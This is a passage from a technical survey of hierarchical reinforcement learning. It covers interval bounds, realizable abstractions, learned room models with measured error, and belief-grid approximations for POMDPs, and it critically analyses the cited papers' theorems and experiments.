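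$$\tilde V_{\inf}(\tilde s) = \max_{o}\Big[\tilde R_{\inf}(\tilde s,o) + \sum_{\tilde s'} \tilde T_{\inf}(\tilde s,o,\tilde s')\,\tilde V_{\inf}(\tilde s')\Big]$$

by repeated substitution, solves the matching equation for $\tilde V_{\sup}$, and in each region picks the option with the best lower value.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least $\tilde V_{\inf}(\tilde s)$ from every state in $\tilde s$. The proof follows the same pattern as the one that counts subsystem runs. From any starting state, one run has at least the lower reward and at least the lower transition values. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, $\tilde V_{\inf}$ is also a lower bound on the success probability, but discounting can make it very loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a robot that is certain to arrive at step 50 has a value of only $0.95^{49} \approx 0.08$.

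The largest difference between an upper and a lower transition value, $\varepsilon_T$, measures how far the high-level process is from having the Markov property. If it is 0, every state in a region behaves alike. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the corresponding gap for rewards, and let $\kappa$ be $\varepsilon_T$ multiplied by the number of regions. If $\kappa < 1-\gamma$, the loss from using the chosen policy $\tilde\rho$ is limited by

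$$J(\rho^*) - J(\tilde\rho) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma-\kappa}\left(\varepsilon_R + \frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$J$ is the expected discounted reward, and $\rho^*$ is the best policy that chooses among the same options based on the exact state.

The condition is hard to meet, since with ten regions and $\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon_T$ must be below 0.005. To limit the loss to 0.1 in a task worth at most 1, $\varepsilon_T$ must be at most about 0.000025, even if the rewards don't vary. The permitted $\varepsilon_T$ approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the theorem does not cover undiscounted success probabilities. The lower value is more useful as a certificate because it doesn't need this condition. The lower transition values out of a region always sum to at most $\gamma$, so the iteration converges. The upper ones can sum to more than 1, in which case $\tilde V_{\sup}$ may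 grow without limit.

A second theorem compares $\tilde\rho$ with the best policy of any kind. It requires deterministic movement, a reward only at the goal, and regions that are bottlenecks, meaning that every route to the goal passes through a connected sequence of them. Together, the theorems are a reason to choose small regions in places the robot cannot avoid.

### Doorways, full rooms and an obstacle

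Most of the experiments use a second algorithm that works with averages and has no guarantee. It trains the options from an assumed entry distribution, estimates their average transition values, and makes a plan. It then runs the plan, records the states in which the robot actually enters each region, mixes them into the assumed distribution, and repeats the process.

In mazes of 9 and 16 rooms, this algorithm clearly outperformed two earlier ones, HIRO and SpectRL. A version that never updated its entry distribution did poorly, and its robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of the regions, where few training runs had started. This is the same error as in the opening example, but in a trained system, because the plan brought the robot to states that the tests had barely covered.

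The choice of regions also affected the results, and doorways gave the highest discounted reward. Squares of the same size in the room centers gave quick but worse results, probably because the robot had to pass through each center instead of cutting diagonally across. Regions that filled whole rooms did badly, which fits the theory, since a large region contains states with very different prospects.

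Jothimurugan and colleagues used the worst-case algorithm in one test, where they placed an obstacle in the middle room so that one of the trained options caused a collision. The algorithm kept the old options, estimated new lower bounds from a few samples and found a detour with a high probability of success. However, the lowest value among sampled starting states is never below the true minimum, so these estimates err on the unsafe side.

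Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that the robot sees its exact state and that the simulator can start from any state. With partial observation, the lower values remain valid if each option starts with an empty memory and the engineer tests it from the hidden entry states. But an option may stop in any of several regions, and a robot that cannot tell which one it has entered does not know which option the plan prescribes next. Neary and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their subsystems has only one successor class. The comparison with the best possible policy also fails, because the theorem assumes options that only a robot with full observation could follow.

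### Tightening ranges by refinement

An interval can also represent a value that nobody has computed yet. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) uses intervals this way for large MDPs made of many similar parts, such as a protocol that repeats one subroutine under changing conditions.

In Junges and Spaan's example, a sender passes a token three times over a channel whose quality $p$ changes between rounds. Each round requires one successful transmission and then one successful acknowledgement. Both succeed with probability $p$ per attempt, so a round takes $2/p$ time units on average. Since $p$ ranges from 8/25 to 25/32, the average is between 2.56 and 6.25 units for one round and between 7.68 and 18.75 for three. Junges and Spaan then divide the values of $p$ into a bad group (8/25 to 2/5), where a round takes 5 to 6.25 units on average,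 and a good group (1/2 to 25/32), where it takes 2.56 to 4. This narrows the bounds on the average total to 10.12 and 14.25. The exact value is about 12.3.

Their program automates this. It bounds a whole group of parts at once, splits the group in two, bounds the halves and periodically recomputes the total. It gives priority to groups with wide ranges that the system is expected to visit often, in keeping with the accumulation formula for the Warthog, where the expected number of runs multiplies each error. For a chosen accuracy $\eta$, it stops when

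$$\eta \cdot \text{upper bound} \le \text{lower bound}.$$

In the token example, the split raises the ratio of the lower to the upper bound from 0.41 to 0.71, so the program would then stop for $\eta = 0.5$ but continue for $\eta = 0.9$.

The benchmarks have between about $10^7$ and $10^9$ states. On the *mail* benchmark, which has 173,857 parts, analysing every part exactly took 552 seconds, while refinement took 21 seconds for $\eta = 0.9$ and 48 for $\eta = 0.95$. Refinement was slower than exact analysis on a network benchmark with fewer parts, taking 33 seconds for $\eta = 0.9$ compared with 23, because most of the time went into reanalysing the high-level model.

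These ranges always shrink to a single number eventually, because each part has exactly one entry state. The range from 0.75 to 0.95 for the flat's doorway cannot shrink, because both ends are already correct.

The engineer can instead split the doorway into two high-level states, one per cell. Depending on where in the west room the robot starts, $w$ reaches the northern cell with probability 0.36 to 0.72 and the southern cell with probability 0.18 to 0.54, and the two probabilities always sum to 0.9. The worst-case success probability for the whole task is then $0.36 \times 0.95 + 0.54 \times 0.75 = 0.747$ and the best is 0.819, so the range narrows from 18 percentage points to about 7.

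Splitting the doorway helps only if the calculation enforces the constraint on the sum of the destination probabilities. The equations of Jothimurugan and colleagues minimise over each destination separately, so splitting lowers the lower bound from 0.675 to $0.36 \times 0.95 + 0.18 \times 0.75 = 0.477$.

Splitting also enlarges the model quickly. According to *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026), a model that divides a continuous space into cells keeps the error of a probability over $T$ steps below $\epsilon$ if each cell has a diameter of at most $\epsilon/(TLD)$. $L$ bounds how quickly the transition probabilities change from state to state, and $D$ is the size of the region that the requirement covers. For a robot described by two coordinates and a heading, halving the permitted error or doubling the number of steps means eight times as many cells and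 up to 64 times as many transition probabilities.

Split models can overestimate success when the agent can't observe the full state. If another subsystem worked better from the southern cell, a model checker would choose it there and $e$ in the northern cell. A robot that can't tell the cells apart can't follow this plan, so the predicted success probability is too high. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the meta-policy before splitting, or by requiring the same choice in both states. Junges and Spaan assume that the model is known, that its states are visible, and that the best way to do each part is best for the whole. If the agent can't see the full state, their upper bound on the best achievable reward still holds, but the lower bound may not, because it refers to policies that use information the agent lacks.

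### Realizable abstractions

The methods described so far start with the options and compute a model from them. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) start with a high-level model and ask whether some option can achieve what the model specifies. Their high-level states are blocks that together cover the environment. The model also records the previous block, because the agent may enter a block at different places depending on where it came from.

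Take a block, the block before it and a high-level action. Let $\tilde h(\bar s')$ be the discounted weight that the model gives to leaving for block $\bar s'$, and $\tilde V$ the reward it promises inside the current block. For an option $o$ that starts in state $s$, let $h^o(\bar s' \mid s)$ and $V^o(s)$ be the weight and reward it actually achieves. The action is $(\alpha,\beta)$-realizable if a single option satisfies

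$$\tilde h(\bar s') - h^o(\bar s' \mid s) \le \beta, \qquad (1-\gamma)\big(\tilde V - V^o(s)\big) \le \alpha$$

for every other block $\bar s'$ and every state $s$ at which the agent can enter from the previous block. An option may exceed the promise by any amount. With $\alpha = \beta = 0$, this resembles the assumption of Neary and colleagues that $p_c$ is no higher than the success probability from any entry state, with discounting in place of time limits.

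In one example, the exit is 11 steps from one entry state and 21 from another. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted values are $0.95^{11} \approx 0.57$ and $0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$. If the model's value is 0.6, its error from the farther entry state is 0.26, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.09. The printed example omits a factor of $1-\gamma = 0.05$ that the definition includes, but multiplying the values and the tolerance by 0.05 doesn't change the conclusion.

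If every action is realizable, a high-level policy worth $\bar V$ in the model corresponds to a combination of options worth $V$ in the environment, with

$$\bar V - V \le \frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta\,|\bar S|}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the number of blocks and $\bar\gamma$ is the model's own discount factor. This does not yet make the policy good, because a model that promises nothing is trivially realizable. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the model to be admissible, meaning that for every option it contains an action that promises at least as much as the option achieves from any entry state. The best policy of an admissible and realizable model then falls short of the true optimum by no more than the bound above.

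Both conditions hold only if one option does nearly as well from the worst entry state as any option does from the best. They therefore limit the same variation that $\varepsilon_T$ measures, and the resulting bound is just as demanding. With three blocks, both discount factors at 0.95, $\alpha = 0$ and the rescaled tolerance of 0.0045, the bound allows a loss of 108, although no policy can earn more than 20.

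Cipollone and colleagues also show that the bound still holds if each option achieves the model's predictions only on average over the entry distribution, provided the finished system produces that distribution. Their learning algorithm, RARL, trains options this way and lowers the model's predicted rewards when the options can't achieve them. But each new option can change where runs begin in the next block. The proof that RARL learns efficiently assumes that older options still achieve the model's predictions when this happens. The paper contains no experiments that would show how often this assumption fails.

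The options and the blocks both assume full observation, because options choose actions based on the exact state and the agent has to notice when it enters a new block. An agent with poor sensors has fewer usable options, so it cannot realize some promises that a fully observing agent could. If it misses a block boundary, it keeps using an option outside the block that the option was trained for.

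### Remembering earlier high-level states

Tracking the previous block tightens a worst-case bound only if different blocks lead to different entry states. Suppose a hallway also led to the flat's doorway, but always through the northern cell. The model could then use a bound of 0.95 for robots from the hallway and 0.75 for those from the west room. Tracking which half of the west room a robot started in would leave the bound at 0.75, because robots from both halves use both cells.

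Remembering the starting half does help when the model uses averages. The model then uses 0.91 for northern starts and 0.83 for southern ones, and its predictions of 0.819 and 0.747 are exact as long as all starts within a half lead to the same mix of doorway cells.

In *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a model without memory gets the possible sequences wrong. A system moves between two cells, $a$ and $b$. When it moves from $a$ to $b$, it lands on a thin line in $b$ and returns to $a$ at the next step. Test runs that start at random points in $b$ almost always miss this line, and from anywhere else in $b$ the system stays in $b$. The resulting model allows the sequence $a, b, b$, which never occurs, and rules out $a, b, a$, which does. A model that also tracks the previous cell handles both sequences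 correctly.

The method lengthens the memory until two successive models produce almost the same sequences. This agreement does not prove that either model is correct, and the convergence proof covers only deterministic systems whose transition probabilities are known exactly.

Later work by Banse and colleagues on transfer operators covers random systems. A model with $n$ cells and a memory of the last $\ell$ cells visited has $n^{\ell+1}$ transition probabilities. For a noisy system in the plane, they compared a 729-cell model without extra memory ($\ell = 1$) to an 81-cell model with $\ell = 2$. Both have 531,441 transition probabilities, but the 81-cell model was closer to the true distribution.

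Adding memory requires more data. Banse and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from a single run of 100,000 steps, which can contain at most 100,000 different transitions, so at least 81% of the entries in each model had no observations. The comparison still favors memory in this example, but it provides little evidence about rare transitions, which often matter most for safety. The proven error bounds don't help much either, because they often exceed 1, the largest possible error.

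This approach works with partial observation because the cells can be the observations a sensor provides. With 25 such cells, increasing the memory from one observation to two and then three reduced the error for most time horizons. However, the models contain no actions, so they describe one fixed controller, and a new policy requires new estimates. The theory also assumes that the system eventually settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. A robot that either stays at the charger forever or fails permanently has no such distribution, so the engineer would have to model it as restarting after each run.

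### What each method costs

For the flat, the options compare as follows.

| Doorway in the model | Predicted success of the whole task | What the engineer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One state, average rate | 0.765, with no guarantee | $e$ from random starts |
| One state, range of rates | 0.675 to 0.855 | $e$ from each doorway cell |
| Two states | 0.747 to 0.819 | also where $w$ ends, from every start |
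| One state, with memory of the starting half | 0.819 (north) or 0.747 (south) | $e$ separately after each kind of start |

Only the range of rates for $e$ remains valid when the engineer retrains $w$. The tighter predictions depend on where $w$ leaves the robot, so they need new measurements.

Memory also multiplies the number of cases to test. If each subsystem can follow any of three others, remembering two earlier subsystems gives nine histories. By the inequality used earlier, each history needs 738 runs for an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence, so each subsystem needs 6,642. If a history occurs in only one of every 100 complete runs, observing it 738 times would take about 74,000 complete runs. Worst-case tests avoid these complete runs if the engineer can place the robot directly in each entry state, but they may miss the worst state if there are infinitely many.

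The approach that takes the least work is therefore to begin with ranges and add detail only if they leave the requirement undecided. For the owner who requires 0.75, the first range of 0.675 to 0.855 is inconclusive. When the model includes memory of the starting half, robots from the north meet the requirement and robots from the south miss it by 0.003. A better policy for getting around the pillar might bring the southern robots up to the requirement, but further analysis would not.

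## Learned finite models of rooms with a measured error

Interval models describe a room only by how often its subsystems succeed. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) learn a finite model of each room's step-by-step behavior and measure the error in its predictions. A program can then compute success rates from the model, and the measured error bounds their distance from the true rates. In the published experiments, this bound is far too large to guarantee anything, even where the predictions are accurate.

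### A known map and unknown rooms

The engineer supplies a map, which is a graph whose vertices are rooms and whose edges are the passages between them. In the running example, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse full of forklifts, workers and other robots. The engineer can easily draw the floor plan but would find it hard to write down how the forklifts behave.

Each room is an MDP that the engineer can simulate but whose transition probabilities are unknown. An entrance function $I_R(s \mid d)$ gives the probability that an agent arriving in room $R$ through passage $d$ starts in state $s$. For every room and exit, a policy is trained to leave through that exit without entering a bad state, such as a collision. These policies are the subsystems, and a planner, the meta-policy, chooses the exit each time the agent enters a room.

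A neural network $\phi$ assigns each state $s$ of a room to one of finitely many model states, and another network supplies the model's transition probabilities $\bar P$. The policy takes only $\phi(s)$ as input, so it can run in both the room and the model. Earlier methods trained a policy first and then distilled it into a simpler one for verification. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), by Delgrange and colleagues, introduced a method that avoids distillation by alternating between improving the model and improving the policy. They assume that $\phi$ never confuses a target state or a bad state with any other, which is as demanding as the perfect exit detection in the labyrinth.

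### From errors per step to an error in the success rate

The transition loss $L$ compares where the agent really goes next with where the model expects it to go:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\frac12 \sum_{\bar s'} \Big|\Pr(\phi(s')=\bar s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(\bar s' \mid \phi(s),a)\Big|\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The average is over states and actions, weighted by how often they occur in the long run. This requires every episode to eventually end in a reset, after which the agent starts again. Let $\xi_{reset}$ be the fraction of time steps spent in the reset state, so that $1/\xi_{reset}$ is the average episode length.

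Let $V(s)$ be the discounted probability of success from state $s$, $\bar V(\phi(s))$ the model's prediction of it, and $g(s)$ the absolute difference between them. If $D(s)$ is the average distance in brackets at state $s$, then

$$g(s) \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')] + \gamma\,D(s).$$

The first term is the error already present at the next state. The second comes from the model sending the agent to the wrong places, which changes the value by at most $D(s)$ because all values lie between 0 and 1. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Averaging both sides therefore gives $\mathbb{E}[g] \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \gamma L$, and so

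$$\mathbb{E}[g] \le \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

This limits the average error over all states, but the engineer needs the error at the start of the task. Since the reset state makes up a fraction $\xi_{reset}$ of the average, its error is at most the average divided by $\xi_{reset}$. The start comes one step after the reset, which removes a factor of $\gamma$:

$$|V_{start} - \bar V_{start}| \le \frac{L}{\xi_{reset}\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

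With $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes averaging 100 steps, the loss is multiplied by 10,000, so it must be at most 0.00001 to keep the error within 0.1.

Much of this looseness is avoidable if a reset counts as a failure, as it usually does in training. Errors can then accumulate only within one episode. Applying the one-step inequality repeatedly until the episode ends gives

$$|V_{start} - \bar V_{start}| \le \frac{L}{\xi_{reset}},$$

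because $L/\xi_{reset}$ is the expected sum of the distances over an episode. Delgrange and colleagues do not state this version. It resembles the accumulation formula for the Warthog, with time steps in place of subsystem runs, and in the example it allows a loss of 0.001.

### Estimating the loss from samples

Because the room's transition probabilities are unknown, Delgrange and colleagues simulate $N$ transitions and look up the probability that the model gave to each one:

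$$\hat L = 1 - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar P(\phi(s_i') \mid \phi(s_i), a_i).$$

About 15,000 independent transitions are enough to ensure that $L < \hat L + 0.01$ with 95% confidence. Bounding the average value gap takes many more, because the sampling error is also divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the sampling error in that bound to at most 0.01 takes about 147 million transitions.

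However, Delgrange and colleagues show in their proof that $\hat L$ estimates an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself. The difference can be large when moves in the room have random outcomes. In the flat, where the wheels slip on one move in ten, a perfect model has a loss of 0, but on average it gives the observed outcome a probability of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so $\hat L$ converges to 0.18. At that value, even the tighter bound exceeds 1 for episodes of six steps.

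More samples of this kind do not help. If the simulator can return to an earlier state, the engineer could instead repeat the same step many times and compare the observed frequencies with the model's probabilities, but this would take many more simulated steps.

### Discounting instead of time limits

The labyrinth's subsystems had fixed time limits. Delgrange and colleagues instead assign the value $\gamma^i$ to an arrival after $i$ steps. If the agent leaves one room after three steps and the next after another three, the product of the two values is $\gamma^3 \cdot \gamma^3 = \gamma^6$, the same value as a single six-step trip. The values of successive rooms can therefore be multiplied like probabilities.

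A discounted value is also the success probability of an agent that breaks down with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. Because this probability is constant, the policies and the planner do not need to track elapsed time, which they would have to do under a shared time limit.

The values are harder to interpret, however. Like those of Jothimurugan and colleagues, they can be very loose lower bounds on the probability of eventual success because of discounting, and they do not correspond to any fixed deadline.

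### Why the planner must remember the entrance

Each state in the high-level model records the agent's current room and the passage it used to enter. If the agent enters room $R$ through $d$ and the planner then chooses exit $d'$, the agent reaches the next room with "probability"

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim I_R(\cdot \mid d)}\big[V^{R,d'}(s)\big],$$

where $V^{R,d'}(s)$ is the discounted value of the policy for that exit. Otherwise it goes to a failure state. The size of this model depends only on the map, however large the rooms are. Since the true values are unknown, the planner uses those computed from the learned room models.

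Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the planner must choose a policy based on which room the agent came from. An agent that enters from one neighbouring room must use the policy for the upper exit, because the policy for the right-hand exit would lead it into a bad state. An agent that enters from another neighbouring room must use the policy for the right-hand exit. They prove that, for a given set of policies, a planner that remembers only the previous room can do as well as one that remembers the entire route.

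Cipollone and colleagues also keep track of the previous block. One step of memory is enough because they assume that the entrance function depends only on the passage, not on where the agent left the previous room or how it got there. The flat does not satisfy this assumption, because a single entrance function for its doorway can't represent both robots from the northern half of the west room and robots from the southern half.

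Moving obstacles cause the same problem. If forklifts can drive between rooms, their positions when the robot enters a room depend on the robot's route and travel time. In the experiments, the adversaries do move between rooms, so the assumption can hold only approximately.

### Training on one entry distribution and running on another

Delgrange and colleagues train the policies in each room separately, starting the agent at entry positions chosen uniformly at random. The measured loss is an average over the states visited in training. It can be invalid for the complete system, where the distribution of entry positions is usually different.

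Suppose a room's model is perfect except behind a pillar, where it is completely wrong. If the agent spends 1% of its training steps there, the training loss is 0.01. If the planner then always sends the agent through a door beside the pillar, and the agent spends half its steps behind the pillar, the loss in operation is 0.5. Without further assumptions, the losses in training and operation may be unrelated.

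Theorem 5 connects them under a coverage condition. Every state of a room that the complete system keeps visiting must also be one that the policy keeps visiting in training. The theorem also requires a learned entrance function $\bar I_R$, which predicts the model state in which the agent enters. The entrance loss $L_I$ is the average total variation distance between this prediction and the true distribution. Then

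$$|V_{start} - \bar V_{start}| \le \frac{L_I + K\,\mathbb{E}_{R,d}[L_{R,d}]}{\xi_{reset}\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where $L_{R,d}$ is the training loss for room $R$ and exit $d$, and $\xi_{reset}$ is the reset frequency of the complete system.

The constant $K$ corrects for the change in entry distribution. It is the largest ratio between how often the complete system visits a state and how often training did, multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when the agent spends many steps in each room. In the pillar example this ratio is 50, and $50 \times 0.01$ gives the true loss of 0.5. If training never visited a state that the complete system keeps visiting, the ratio would be infinite, which is why the theorem needs the coverage condition.

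$K$ depends on the planner, so the engineer can't calculate it from the training runs alone. Delgrange and colleagues give a formula that uses only the entry distributions. It takes the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and operation and raises it to the power of the number of states. For the 1,600 states of the first labyrinth, a 1% difference in the entry probabilities gives a factor of more than 8 million.

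The theorem therefore justifies training rooms separately, since reducing the room losses and the entrance loss to zero also removes the error for the whole task. It is much less useful for calculating the remaining error. A success rate that holds from every entry state, as Neary and colleagues require, does not depend on such a constant and remains valid if the planner changes.

### Results in a grid world and in Doom

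The first experiments use a grid world with rooms of 20 by 20 cells. Adversaries follow the walls, chase the agent or move at random. The agent loses a life if an adversary touches it or time runs out. The second environment is an eight-room map in the video game Doom, where enemies pursue and attack the agent and new ones appear about every 60 steps.

In each environment, Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies, one per exit direction, and used them in all rooms. A single policy trained by a standard algorithm on the whole nine-room grid struggled to learn the task, even with three lives and a longer time limit. The upper bounds on the transition loss, with 95% confidence, were:

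| Exit direction | Grid world | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Left | 0.778 | 0.449 |
| Up | 0.496 | 0.379 |
| Down | 0.481 | 0.481 |

They then increased the number of rooms in the grid world and the number of adversaries in both environments without retraining the policies or room models. The next table compares the predicted and measured discounted values for $\gamma = 0.99$ and gives the undiscounted success rate.

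| Environment | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 1 | 11 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms | 3 | 11 | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 3 | 23 | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 5 | 23 | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 7 | 47 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 8 | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
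| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 14 | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 20 | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, the predictions are close to the measured values even with more than twice the original number of enemies. The theoretical bounds are too loose to explain this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the smallest loss in the first table, 0.32, gives a bound above 32 on an error that cannot exceed 1, even for one-step episodes. The tighter bound without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 1 once episodes last four steps. The close agreement is therefore an empirical result about this map, much like the matching curves in the labyrinth. The enemies' random movements inflate $\hat L$, so the true losses may be well below the estimates, but the experiments don't show by how much.

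In the grid world, every prediction is too high, which is the unsafe direction. With nine rooms and three lives, the model predicts a value of 0.434, about 43 times the measured 0.010. The predictions are discounted values, so they should match the measured discounted values. Delgrange and colleagues instead call the predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the measured values and the success rates.

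The model appears to badly underestimate how long the agent takes. A value of 0.434 corresponds to succeeding every time in about 83 steps, whereas the measured value and success rate together correspond to successful runs of about 420 steps.

In the table, raising the number of lives in the nine-room grid from one to three improves the success rate from 0.547 to 0.700 but lowers the measured value from 0.075 to 0.010. This drop is puzzling because extra lives could not lower the discounted value if the agent behaved the same way until it lost its first life. The agent can see how many lives it has, so its behaviour may have changed, but Delgrange and colleagues do not discuss this.

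The loss gives some indication of which model is better, since it is lower in Doom for three of the four directions and about equal for the fourth. With only two environments, this is weak evidence that engineers can use the loss to rank models.

### When the input is not the full state

The theory treats the agent's input as a fully observed state. In Doom, the input is a single 60 by 45 pixel image and the agent's velocity, viewing angle and health. Delgrange and colleagues state that the additional measurements make this observation Markovian. That seems unlikely, because the image does not show enemies behind the agent. An attack is more likely if an enemy has just moved out of view, but the current image does not show that this has happened.

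The bound can still hold in this case, although Delgrange and colleagues do not make the argument. Its proof requires a Markovian environment state, which can include the positions of unseen enemies, and a function $\phi$ of that state. A function that uses only the camera image qualifies, provided that it still distinguishes every target and bad state. Missing information then increases the transition loss. Suppose two equally common situations look the same, but the same action leads to a different model state from each. The best single prediction gives each outcome probability one half, so the distance is 0.5 in both situations. Further training can't reduce this distance unless the agent gets a memory or better sensors.

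*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) extends learned models to POMDPs by adding a belief as memory. During training, the algorithm has access to the hidden state, for example from a simulator or extra sensors in a laboratory. It learns a smaller POMDP and a network that updates an approximate belief after each action and observation. The finished policy uses only this belief.

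Their bound on the average value gap includes the transition loss, a loss for wrongly predicted observations and a loss for errors in the belief update. It also includes a term that compares the outcome from the true model state with the outcome from a state drawn from the belief. This term can remain large even if the learning is perfect. For example, it is one half when the belief is correctly split between two states that lead to different places. The bound is therefore loosest where the observations leave the most uncertainty. With rewards of at most 1 per step, it also multiplies the transition loss by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 9,900 for $\gamma = 0.99$, while the values cannot exceed 100.

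In one experiment, the agent had to name the suit of a card it had seen eight steps earlier, and only the new algorithm of the three tested learned to do so. This is evidence that the learned belief works as a memory, but it does not test the bound. Avalos and colleagues leave formally verifiable policies for POMDPs to future work.

Partial observation is easier to handle if each observation identifies the hidden state. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner's only extra task is then to find a decoder, and the amount of data it needs depends on the number of hidden states instead of the number of possible observations. The flat does not meet this condition because many of its cells look alike.

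If the POMDP is known, engineers can avoid learning a model. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses sampling to propose a policy with finite memory and then checks it against the POMDP. The policy and the POMDP together form an ordinary Markov chain, so there is no abstraction error. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a POMDP into smaller ones, for example by splitting a large area into parts. The main practical advantage of Delgrange and colleagues' approach is that it needs only a simulator.

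### Keeping the measured error up to date

A measured loss also becomes outdated when the policy changes, because the new policy visits different states. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves that data from an old policy can still bound the value gap for a new one if the ratio of new to old probability stays below $1/\gamma$ for every action. For $\gamma = 0.99$, an action's probability can rise by only about 1%, for example from 0.50 to 0.505, so larger changes require new data.

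*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes current estimates of abstraction error as "conservative and often static". In its example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in the central corridor discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes measuring the error separately for different parts of the environment and updating it as the robot collects data, so that a verifier could mark the shortcut as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and does not yet provide an algorithm for doing this.

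## Finite models built from beliefs about the hidden state

An engineer who knows the POMDP can use beliefs as the model's states to avoid the errors that missing information causes in the learned room models. There are usually infinitely many beliefs, so a program has to replace them with a finite set.

### The process over beliefs

If the agent takes action $a$ in belief $b$, it observes $z$ with probability $\Pr(z \mid a,b)$, and Bayes' rule gives its next belief. These probabilities define an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent can calculate its belief, so this MDP is fully observed. The best probability of reaching the target from $b$, written $V(b)$, is the same in this MDP as in the POMDP.

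*Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives a small example with infinitely many beliefs. An agent starts in state $s_0$, which looks the same as $s_1$. One action moves it from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with probability one half and otherwise changes nothing. A second action ends the task, successfully from $s_1$ and unsuccessfully from $s_0$. After $n$ attempts to move, the agent is still in $s_0$ with probability $(1/2)^n$, so every attempt produces a new belief. Ending the task then succeeds with probability $1-(1/2)^n$. More attempts bring this probability as close to 1 as desired, but no policy attains 1.

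Their method assumes that the agent can see when it has reached the target. They justify this by adding a special observation to the target states. This doesn't change the probability of reaching the target, because nothing the agent does afterwards matters. The same change would not be harmless in a system of subsystems, where the system could use the new observation to determine when to switch between them.

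### Replacing a belief with a mix of grid beliefs

Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, build on a 1991 construction by Lovejoy that keeps only a finite grid of beliefs. If the agent would reach a belief $b$ outside the grid, they write it as a weighted mix of nearby grid beliefs,

$$b = \sum_i \delta_i\, b_i, \qquad \delta_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \delta_i = 1,$$

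and the finite model moves to each $b_i$ with probability $\delta_i$ instead.

Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden bit that is 1 with probability 0.3. Its best guess is 0, which is right with probability 0.7. If the grid contains only the beliefs 0 and 1, the model moves to "certainly 0" with probability 0.7 and to "certainly 1" with probability 0.3. The agent guesses correctly in both cases, so the model predicts success with probability 1.0, as if the bit were visible. Adding 0.5 to the grid corrects this. Since $0.3 = 0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5$, the predicted probability of success becomes $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

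The error is never in the other direction. The success probability of a fixed policy is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of $b$. $V$ is the upper envelope of all these linear functions and is therefore convex:

$$V\Big(\sum_i \delta_i b_i\Big) \le \sum_i \delta_i V(b_i).$$

In effect, the agent in the finite model learns which grid belief it is in. This extra information is useless only if one policy is best at all the neighboring grid beliefs. For the bit, guessing 0 is best at every belief between 0 and 0.5, which is why the second grid was exact.

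A grid with more points can be less accurate. With steps of 1/3, the belief 0.5 becomes an equal mix of 1/3 and 2/3. A guess is right with probability 2/3 at either of these points, so the model predicts 0.67. The true value is 0.5, which a grid with steps of 1/2 would give exactly. The error can also persist however long the agent waits. If the bit starts at 0 and flips unseen with probability 0.1 at each step, the agent's belief approaches 0.5, but the model with steps of 1/3 never predicts less than 0.67. Doubling the resolution keeps every old grid point, so no useful points are lost.

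Fine grids also become very large. For 15 hidden states that look the same, a grid with steps of 1/4 has 3,060 beliefs, and one with steps of 1/12 has about 9.7 million.

### Refining the grid

The program of Bork and colleagues, part of Storm, generates only the grid beliefs that the model can reach. It stops exploring at some beliefs and assigns each the best success probability the agent could achieve if it saw the state, averaged over the hidden states. This is again an upper bound, and for the hidden bit it would be 1.0. A poor bound causes little error at a belief that the agent rarely reaches, at most 0.01 if the agent reaches it with probability 0.01.

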